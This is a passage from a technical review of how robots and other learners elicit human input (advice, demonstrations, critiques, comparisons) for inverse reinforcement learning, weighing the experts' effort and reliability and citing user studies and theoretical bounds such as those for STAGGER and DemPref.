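Marking the best part scored worst on nearly every measure in both halves. It took the longest, and participants rated it the hardest and most frustrating. This matters for active IRL because Brown and colleagues' critique queries require the expert to do much the same thing. A critique contains more detail than a thumbs up, but the expert has to find where each good or bad stretch begins and ends.

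The reaction times did not match the ratings. In the spacecraft task, people reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down, perhaps because their hands were busy. In the caption task, they reacted fastest during the activity they rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on that activity and so had more chances to respond to the circle. Which input appeared hardest therefore depended on which measure was used.

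A single workload score can also hide a trade between kinds of effort. *DexDirect* (2026) describes a system in which people guide a robot arm directly to record demonstrations. Users rated its mental demand at 1.77, compared with 3.19 for a system called TeleDex, and their overall workload was also lower, but they had to move the arm themselves. That trade would suit most people, but perhaps not someone who has a weak shoulder or has to move the arm all day.

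People who find questions pointless may stop answering them. Cakmak and Thomaz report that in their earlier work, teachers sometimes ignored a robot's questions, especially ones they thought were bad. A simulated expert will answer the same useless question indefinitely, so experiments without people can't detect this problem.

### Labels that contradict the expert's own behaviour

The clearest evidence that answers can be unreliable comes from Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students taught a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student provided two sets of data:

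- 60 demonstrations, given with a game controller;
- 20 of those demonstrations plus 40 recordings of the robot's own attempts, which the student watched at half speed while marking with a mouse what the robot should have done.

Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%. Both training sets contained 60 trajectories, so they would have seemed equally burdensome for the expert if judged by the number of trajectories.

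The robot's attempts often led to awkward states that a competent person would never have reached, so the labels may have described behaviour that was harder to learn. To test whether the labels were also inaccurate, Laskey and colleagues had five of the students give new demonstrations and then try to reproduce their own controls in the labelling interface. The correlation between the labels and the original controls was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm, which means that the labels for extending the arm accounted for about 5% of the variation in what the students had done.

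The students were labelling their own demonstrations, so unfamiliar states can't explain this mismatch. The change from a controller to a mouse might explain some of it, and so might the lack of feedback. Someone steering a robot sees the result of each movement and corrects it with the next, whereas someone labelling a recording has to predict the result. An adviser who only has to say "brake rather than accelerate" should find this easier than the students, who had to specify movements of up to a centimetre or 1.5 degrees.

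The same paper shows why simulated noise is a poor substitute for human error. In a simulated grid, the researchers replaced 30% of the labels at random, and a flexible learner still did about equally well with labels and with demonstrations. Random errors average out as data accumulate, but the errors of people who consistently misjudge how far to push would not. The artificial errors in the experiments on IRL advice may therefore be too mild as well.

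### Do people choose useful input?

Odom and Natarajan expected that experts left to themselves would repeat what the demonstrations already show. The closest human test of this idea is *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012), which recruited 80 people online to teach an IRL learner how to cross a map. Participants clicked on a starting square and the program drew the best path from there. Nobody could make a mistake in the demonstration itself, so the study measured only how well people choose what to show.

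Ten participants were told to pick the most informative paths. The other ten were also told to show every type of terrain and to start where several routes are good options. The table shows how many people in each group chose optimally and what share of the possible rewards remained after their demonstrations.

| Task | Optimal, unaided | Optimal, guided | Rewards left, unaided | Rewards left, guided | Rewards left, best choice |
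|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terrains, equal cost | 3 | 4 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Two terrains, one ten times as costly | 0 | 4 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two targets, equal value | 2 | 6 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Two targets, one worth double | 0 | 3 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Only five of the 40 unaided participants chose optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 who had guidance. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but when the tasks are considered separately, the reduction in remaining rewards was statistically significant only in the second task. (The paper's text gives the third task, which contradicts its table.) Most people still fell well short of the best choice. Some assumed that the longest path would teach the most, and others started too close to the goal.

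When the starting squares were chosen at random, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations in the first two tasks, and eight times as many in the other two, to do as well as it did with the best choices.

The guidance sends people to places where two routes are almost equally good, because a choice there gives the most information about the exact trade-off. As with the exact braking distance, a Boltzmann-rational expert also makes the most mistakes there. This experiment couldn't reveal that drawback because the program drew the correct path for the participants, and most demonstrators don't have such help.

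Guidance also worked for simpler learning problems. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), people taught a program to sort examples into two categories, and instructions on how to teach substantially improved their choices in three different domains. One set of instructions was for teaching a rule that requires certain features to have certain values. If three out of ten yes-or-no features matter, five examples are enough:

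1. Show an example that fits the rule.
2. Show another that fits, with all seven irrelevant features reversed.
3. Show three that don't fit, each differing from a fitting example in one relevant feature.

People often don't find such a sequence by themselves. Someone who can state the rule doesn't need to find one, which is a good reason to accept general advice when the learner can use it.

Learning how to teach also takes effort. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports attempts to train people to compare behaviours the way the learning algorithm assumes. When participants had to learn both a regret-based rule and a second task, the training didn't shift their answers towards the rule. The researchers suspect mental overload, and participants' survey answers gave some support for this. Advisers to Kunapuli and colleagues' program would face a similar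 demand, since they have to distinguish preferences about long-term value from those about immediate reward.

Experts who correct a robot while it acts also have to decide when to intervene. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks $(ST)^2$* (2025), five users said they had trouble timing their corrections, and non-experts tended to keep correcting until the task ended. Teaching the task in separate segments felt less rushed.

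No published study appears to have measured how much of a burden it is for people to tell an IRL learner which actions to prefer and which to avoid. The two 2026 studies by Merker and colleagues come closest. In both, the robot named a neglected feature, but participants answered with demonstrations or comparisons instead of writing advice.

### What to show with an isolated state

In most earlier work on active IRL, the learner asks the expert for an action in one state at a time, as Bajgar and colleagues point out. In theory this is enough, because the state of an MDP includes everything relevant to the decision, but a picture of the state may leave some of it out. A snapshot of a yellow light doesn't show how fast the car is going or whether it has already begun to brake, both of which a driver on the road would know.

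For some tasks, a question about a single state makes little sense to a person. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, consider it impractical to ask for a single movement command in a single arm position. People know how to pour water, but not what velocity each part of the movement requires.

An isolated state is therefore probably harder to judge than one the expert reaches while acting, though the evidence is indirect. The students who labelled recordings saw what had led up to each state, but they could not see what their corrections would do, and their labels were poor. A proper test would ask the same people about the same states in the same answer format, once from a still image and once in the middle of the task.

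Until someone runs that test, an interface for advice could reasonably show:

- the few seconds before the state;
- a short simulation of what each action would lead to;
- the feature the learner is unsure about;
- an option to answer "it depends" or "I can't tell".

People use this kind of context when they ask questions themselves. In a second study, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people videos of unfamiliar tasks and let them ask whatever they wanted. They asked about 41 questions each, and 82% concerned features, such as whether the colour of a block mattered. More than half of the feature questions came with a gesture or an action, such as holding up the green circle or trying several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can also move a bottle up and down while asking about height, which spares the person a description in coordinates.

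Giving the expert context also has drawbacks. Watching a simulation for every question can take longer than answering it. If the learner's model of the world is wrong, the simulation will mislead the expert, and if the interface highlights the action the learner would take, a tired expert may just agree with it. Changing the subject between questions also takes effort, so Cakmak and Thomaz suggest asking related questions together. An acquisition function that always picks the most informative state doesn't account for this effort, and may switch between a motorway and a car park with every query.

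### A trial run with a few experts

Before choosing a method, a project team can measure all this in a trial that takes about an hour per expert. The trial should use the real interface, and half the experts should try the candidate methods in the opposite order, so that practice and tiredness don't favour one method.

1. Choose about 30 states with a reference answer. In a simulator with a known reward, the answer is the action with the highest Q-value. Elsewhere, two other experts can agree on one. Some of the states should be ones that no demonstration visits.
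2. Before asking anything, give the expert ten minutes to write whatever advice seems useful. Note how long each statement takes and how many of the 30 states it covers.
3. Ask about the 30 states, and time each question from when it appears until the expert confirms an answer. For demonstrations, include failed attempts. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) does this by timing people from the start of training until they have given ten successful demonstrations.
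4. After a break, repeat 20 of the questions without announcing it.
5. Give the expert a short workload questionnaire after each method. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) uses seven-point scales for mental demand, physical demand, effort, frustration and satisfaction with the result, and also asks which method people would use again.
6. Compare the answers with the reference, and record how much reward each mistake would cost.

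Reporting the questionnaire scales separately is better than averaging them. It is also better to compare methods using the same person's ratings, since one expert may give a 3 to an experience that another would give a 5.

Agreement on the repeated questions gives a first estimate of reliability. If an expert picks the better of two actions with probability $p$ each time, independently, the two answers agree with probability

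$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

for an expert who is right at least half the time. Agreement of 82% corresponds to being right 90% of the time, and agreement of 58% to being right 70% of the time. Twenty repeats give only a rough figure. If 82% of them agree, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 99%, so it helps to pool several experts or to repeat more questions.

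An expert's agreement with himself can't reveal systematic mistakes. A driver who always says "keep going" at stop signs never contradicts himself, and the formula would give him an error rate of zero. Only comparing his answers with reference answers can reveal the mistake, so the reference answers shouldn't come from him.

In a simulator with known Q-values, researchers can also use the trial to check the $\beta$ that the learner assumes. If an expert chooses correctly 90% of the time between two actions whose Q-values differ by one unit, the Boltzmann formula gives $\beta = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the expert is right only 62% of the time, $\beta$ is about 0.5, as in the yellow-light example where the learner stopped asking too early.

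## Deciding between advice, demonstrations and other input

After a trial like this, a team still has to decide how to use the expert's time. The closest theoretical result comes from imitation learning, in which the learner copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, show that the choice between questions and demonstrations depends on whether one measures the expert's effort by trajectory (a complete run through the task) or by state.

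### Counting trajectories or counting states

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, looks for the policy that best predicts the expert's recorded actions. But a small error can take the learner to a state that the recordings don't contain, where it is likely to make another. In interactive methods, the learner acts and the expert then says what the learner should have done in the states it reached.

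If we measure the expert's effort by the number of trajectories they label, interactive methods can't beat behaviour cloning in general. Li and Zhang take this result from a 2024 paper by Foster, Block and Misra. Suppose an episode's total reward is between 0 and $R$, and the expert's policy is one of $B$ candidates. With $N$ demonstrations, behaviour cloning falls short of the expert's total reward by at most about $R \log B / N$.

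Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. Their method, STAGGER, repeats four steps:

1. It runs its current policy for one episode.
2. It picks one of the visited states at random.
3. It asks the expert for the right action there.
4. It gives less weight to candidate policies that considered this action unlikely.

At the end, it picks one of the policies it used along the way at random. With $n$ labels, its loss is at most about $\mu H \log B / n$. Here $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. (The paper's definition has the opposite sign, which suits costs rather than rewards.)

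Now suppose one query costs as much as $C$ demonstrated states. The price of $n$ queries would then buy $Cn/H$ demonstrations, and behaviour cloning would lose at most about $RH \log B/(Cn)$. STAGGER has the better guarantee if

$$C < \frac{R}{\mu}.$$

Li and Zhang require $C$ to be much smaller than $R/\mu$, which is safer because these bounds leave out constants. If a drive is worth 100 points and missing an exit loses at most 2, the ratio is 50, so queries can be fairly burdensome. If a single mistake can cause a crash that loses all 100 points, the ratio is 1 and the advantage disappears.

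STAGGER saves the expert work by asking about only one state per attempt. Li and Zhang also tested a version that asks the expert to label every state. It did much worse than STAGGER on two simulated robots whose episodes continued after the robot had failed, because the expert had to label long stretches of useless behaviour. They suggest a compromise, such as asking about 50 states per attempt.

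### Demonstrations first, then questions

STAGGER starts without any demonstrations, so its early attempts are poor. WARM-STAGGER first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a set of demonstrations and then continues like STAGGER. Its guarantee is nearly as good as the better of the guarantees for the two methods it combines.

Li and Zhang built a task in which the combination does much better than either method. An agent earns rewards on the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally it moves to a safe slope, from which the expert returns to the edge. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, and an agent that hasn't learned to leave stays there for the rest of the episode.

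The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. STAGGER could query the expert there, but its early policies keep falling off the cliff. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and needs only a few labels to learn the way out of the rest area. In a simulation with 200 states on the edge, 200 demonstrated states were too few, and the learner still had to explore the edge first. With 800 demonstrated states, WARM-STAGGER needed far fewer labels than demonstrations or STAGGER alone.

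The other experiments used four simulated robots with continuous states and actions, and episodes of 1,000 steps. A trained neural network played the expert.

| Cost of a query, in demonstrated states | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STAGGER | Better and steadier than behaviour cloning, with smaller gains on the two easier robots |
| 1 | WARM-STAGGER | About as good as STAGGER, and better on one robot |
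| 2 | WARM-STAGGER | Better than both other methods on all four robots, given a suitable share of demonstrations |

The researchers tried spending an eighth, a quarter or half of the labels on demonstrations, but a user wouldn't know in advance which share is suitable. The researchers also gave STAGGER half as many labels as behaviour cloning, and it matched or beat behaviour cloning on several robots.

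All these results concern learning a policy directly, so the guarantees don't carry over to IRL. An IRL learner that knows where actions lead could infer from the demonstrations that the edge is valuable and then plan its own way out of the rest area. Demonstrations can therefore be more useful to a reward learner than to one that only copies actions, which weakens the case for asking the expert. But the expert's answer can also be more useful in IRL, because it may reveal something about the reward in other states.

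The way of counting also applies to people, as does the case for starting with demonstrations and then asking about the states they miss, but two of the assumptions are harder to meet. The theory requires an expert who is always consistent, unlike the students whose labels contradicted their own driving of the robot. Li and Zhang also assume that letting an unfinished policy act adds no burden, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a public road.

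### A break-even calculation

Suppose that:

- a demonstration takes 20 seconds and gives 200 labelled states;
- a query takes 5 seconds, including the time to read it;
- the expert is equally reliable in both.

A demonstrated state then costs 0.1 seconds, so a query has to be worth

$$\frac{5}{20/200} = 50$$

demonstrated states. This is the cost ratio $C$ in Li and Zhang's condition. For STAGGER to have the better guarantee, one mistake would have to cost well under 2% of the total reward. Their experiments went only as far as a ratio of 2, so they offer no evidence at 50.

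The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | A query must be worth |
|---|---|
| None | 50 demonstrated states |
| With resets and failed attempts, a usable demonstration takes 60 seconds | 17 demonstrated states |
| Only 10 of the 200 states involve a separate decision | 2.5 demonstrated decisions |
| Both of these changes | 0.8 demonstrated decisions |
| Answers to queries are right 70% of the time instead of 90% | About 225 demonstrated states |

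The third row is often the most realistic, because states recorded a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and a driver on an empty motorway may make only a few decisions in 20 seconds. The last row uses the earlier estimate that the less reliable expert has to answer about 4.5 times as many yes-or-no questions.

The value of a query also varies from state to state. Another question about ordinary motorway driving is unlikely to be as useful as 50 demonstrated states, but a question about a skid may be more useful than any number of them, because a careful driver never demonstrates one. Giving advice for a whole cluster of states also reduces the time spent per state. If an answer takes ten seconds and correctly covers 100 states, the expert spends 0.1 seconds per state, the same as for the demonstration.

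### Critiques of trajectory segments

Besides giving advice or demonstrations, an expert can critique a trajectory by marking its good and bad segments. The expert needs to recognise mistakes but doesn't have to perform the task or know which actions the robot has. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) mentions a robot that contacts a remote call centre when it runs into trouble.

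The ARC method samples reward functions that fit the expert's answers so far and finds the best trajectory under each. It then shows the expert the trajectory whose labels are expected to change the distribution over reward functions the most. Each segment's label applies to every action in it, so a few marks can label many actions.

Cui and Niekum tested ARC with a simulated expert on 8-by-8 grids, using 100 random grids for each level of complexity. They compared it with the entropy-based method of Lopes, Melo and Montesano, in which the expert names the right action in separate states. On the most complex grids, each round covered one eight-step trajectory for ARC or eight separate states for the entropy-based method. The entropy-based method did better per round at first, but ARC slowly caught up. This makes sense because, with four possible actions, labelling one "bad" rules out only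 that action, while naming the right one rules out the other three.

ARC did best per unit of effort, but the researchers counted marking a segment boundary and naming an action as one unit each. A trajectory had only two or three segments on average, so a critique counted as far less effort than eight separate answers. This advantage disappears if marking and judging a segment takes more than about three times as long as naming an action. The researchers didn't test how long these tasks take people, and finding the best part of a recorded landing was the hardest activity in the spacecraft study.

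ARC also handles ties between actions badly. It assumes that an expert labels an action "good" with the same probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert would choose it. If three actions are equally good and the fourth is bad, each good action gets a probability of at most one third, although a competent expert would call all three good. Someone using critiques in a task with many ties should change this formula.

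### Comparisons of trajectories or actions

Comparing two trajectories suits people who can't control the robot, but each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal.

*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a bad pair to compare. If a car should merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour, asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better divides the range in half, but a person can't tell the difference, so the answer is nearly random. Volume removal, an earlier method, can even select two identical trajectories, because it selects questions whose answers are hard to predict. Choosing questions by mutual information fixes this, as it did for the jail in the 6-by-6 grid. In simulations, offering the answer "about equal" also reduced the number of wrong answers.

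The expert can also compare two actions instead of two trajectories. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the robot asks for these comparisons while it is working, but only if the answer is likely to improve what it does next. Such a comparison is close to advice with one preferred and one avoided action.

Suppose driving on is worth 6, and braking is worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability. Without asking, the robot drives on and gets 6. With a reliable answer, it brakes when braking is worth 10 and drives on otherwise, for an average of 8. The question is worth 2, and the robot asks if this exceeds a threshold that the user sets. (The printed formula picks the best action separately under every possible reward, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The calculation here follows the paper's description in words.)

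In a driving simulation, this method scored significantly higher than two simpler ones while asking fewer questions. Myers and colleagues also report that people preferred its questions and its driving. However, the robot needs Q-values for a range of possible preferences before it starts, so the method is better suited to a car adapting to a new passenger than to one learning a new task.

### A demonstration followed by comparisons

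Bıyık and colleagues developed DemPref, a method in which the learner forms a rough idea of the reward from demonstrations and then chooses comparisons to refine it. They prove that, under their model of the expert, this order gives at least as much information as starting with comparisons. In the proof, a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the learner can choose better comparisons after seeing one. In simulations, starting with demonstrations had a consistent but small advantage.

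Including a demonstration at all made a larger difference. The table shows how many comparisons a simulated user had to answer for the learner to reach the same accuracy.

| Task | With one demonstration | Without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft but worse for the robot arm. The researchers attribute the robot arm result to lower-quality demonstrations, which made the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

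Fifteen people also tested the method on a real robot arm, which they controlled with a keyboard. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations and ordinary IRL, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the robot trained with comparisons significantly better at the task and preferred training it that way. In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that it didn't try to reach a nearby goal.

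Participants did not find the combined method significantly easier. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 questions take more than 11 minutes of waiting. The study also didn't give both methods the same amount of the expert's time, so it doesn't show which one teaches more per minute.

DemPref can account for the expert's time when deciding whether to continue. It subtracts a time penalty from the information each question is expected to provide, and stops when the result is negative for even the best question. If a user considers one bit worth ten seconds, the penalty for a five-second question is 0.5 bits. The learner would ask a question expected to provide 0.7 bits but not one expected to provide 0.4. The same idea could help choose between kinds of input. A comparison expected to provide 0.6 bits in ten seconds gives slightly more information per second than a demonstration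 expected to provide 3 bits in a minute. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the learner's model of the expert.

### Recent comparisons of input types

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated input in ten environments, including robot locomotion and motorway driving. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. In the other two, the expert either scored a cluster of similar states and actions or said which of two clusters was better. These two generally led to the best behaviour, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

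This is encouraging for advice about clusters, but the comparison favours such advice. The simulated expert scored each cluster with its true average reward, and a person who could do the same would hardly need IRL to find the reward. Choosing the better of two clusters is more realistic. Metz and colleagues also matched the amounts of data but not the effort of providing them. The experiments used 10,000 clusters, which would take a person almost 14 hours at five seconds per answer.

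*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. In an emergency stop, someone halts the robot, and the learner interprets this as a preference for staying put over carrying on. With five pieces of input, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most and emergency stops the least. With unlimited input, comparisons narrowed them down the most.

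The ranking changes because a demonstration compares the expert's path with every alternative from the same starting state, but doesn't rank those alternatives against each other. Comparisons can rank any two paths, so enough of them would reveal that the expert who always takes the muffin prefers cake to soup. Advice about actions also compares options from a single state, so it can't reveal everything that unlimited comparisons can. That limit is unlikely to matter to an expert with time for only 20 answers.

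How the input was chosen mattered at least as much as its type. When a teacher who knew the true reward carefully chose the environments and the input, all four types led to almost no regret in new environments. When the input was random, emergency stops beat comparisons in a task with lava, because people stop a robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch it. Larian and colleagues simulated all the input and assumed it contained no mistakes.

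*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which graded comparisons taught a learner more than a plain choice between two behaviours did. An expert who can easily say "much better" or "slightly better" should therefore have that option.

### A procedure by situation

More than one row of the following table may apply. For example, a careful driver can demonstrate normal driving but still has to give advice about skids. The table is best read from the top, because more demonstrations would not solve either of the first two problems.

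| Situation | Ask for first | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| Some states are too dangerous for anyone to visit | Advice about features or clusters, with simulated examples | Emergency stops in a simulator |
| The demonstrator keeps making the same mistakes | Advice, preferably from a second person | Comparisons between the habit and an alternative |
| The expert can act well | One good demonstration, or a few | Comparisons for open trade-offs, and advice where recordings are missing |
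| The expert can judge but not act | Comparisons of trajectories or actions | Critiques of short trajectories |

The evidence on dangerous states comes from simulations. In the navigation task described earlier, a learner used questions about hypothetical behaviour to learn to recognise unsafe states it had never entered, and action advice worked better than guessing in states without demonstrations. Results from Larian and colleagues' lava task support using emergency stops. Only argument supports the claim that people can give correct advice about such states. A driver who has never skidded may confidently give the wrong advice to brake hard, so it is sensible to ask two people separately, including someone with relevant training if possible. Advice also doesn't give the size of the penalty. To find it, one could ask whether arriving ten minutes later is better than a 1% higher risk of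 a collision, but this suggestion too is supported only by argument.

The evidence for using advice when a demonstrator errs systematically also comes mainly from simulations. Odom and Natarajan showed that correct advice can overcome repeated mistakes, both in IRL and in learning to imitate a driver. It is less certain that the person who makes the mistakes can also give the correct advice. Bıyık and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Basu and others suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, but this doesn't show that they notice their own mistakes. Only argument supports the preference for a second adviser and the use of comparisons to expose a habit.

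The recommendation for an expert who can act well has the strongest support, including the study with 15 people, the simulations in which one demonstration saved 10 to 25 comparisons, and Larian and colleagues' results for five pieces of input. Li and Zhang's experiments support the same order for learning a policy. None of these studies tested advice as the second step, so only argument supports choosing it over comparisons there. Advice seems better when the expert can state a rule that covers many states, and comparisons when the question is how much of one feature to give up for another.

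If an expert can judge but not act, Myers and colleagues' simulation and user study support asking the expert to compare actions, at least when the robot already has a range of possible preferences to choose from. The DemPref simulations, whose tasks had only a few features, suggest planning for 20 to 35 comparisons if there is no demonstration to start from. Critiques are the second choice because they have done well only with a simulated expert. If the expert can explain in words what went wrong, a rule about a feature may replace many comparisons, but no study cited here has directly tested one against the other.
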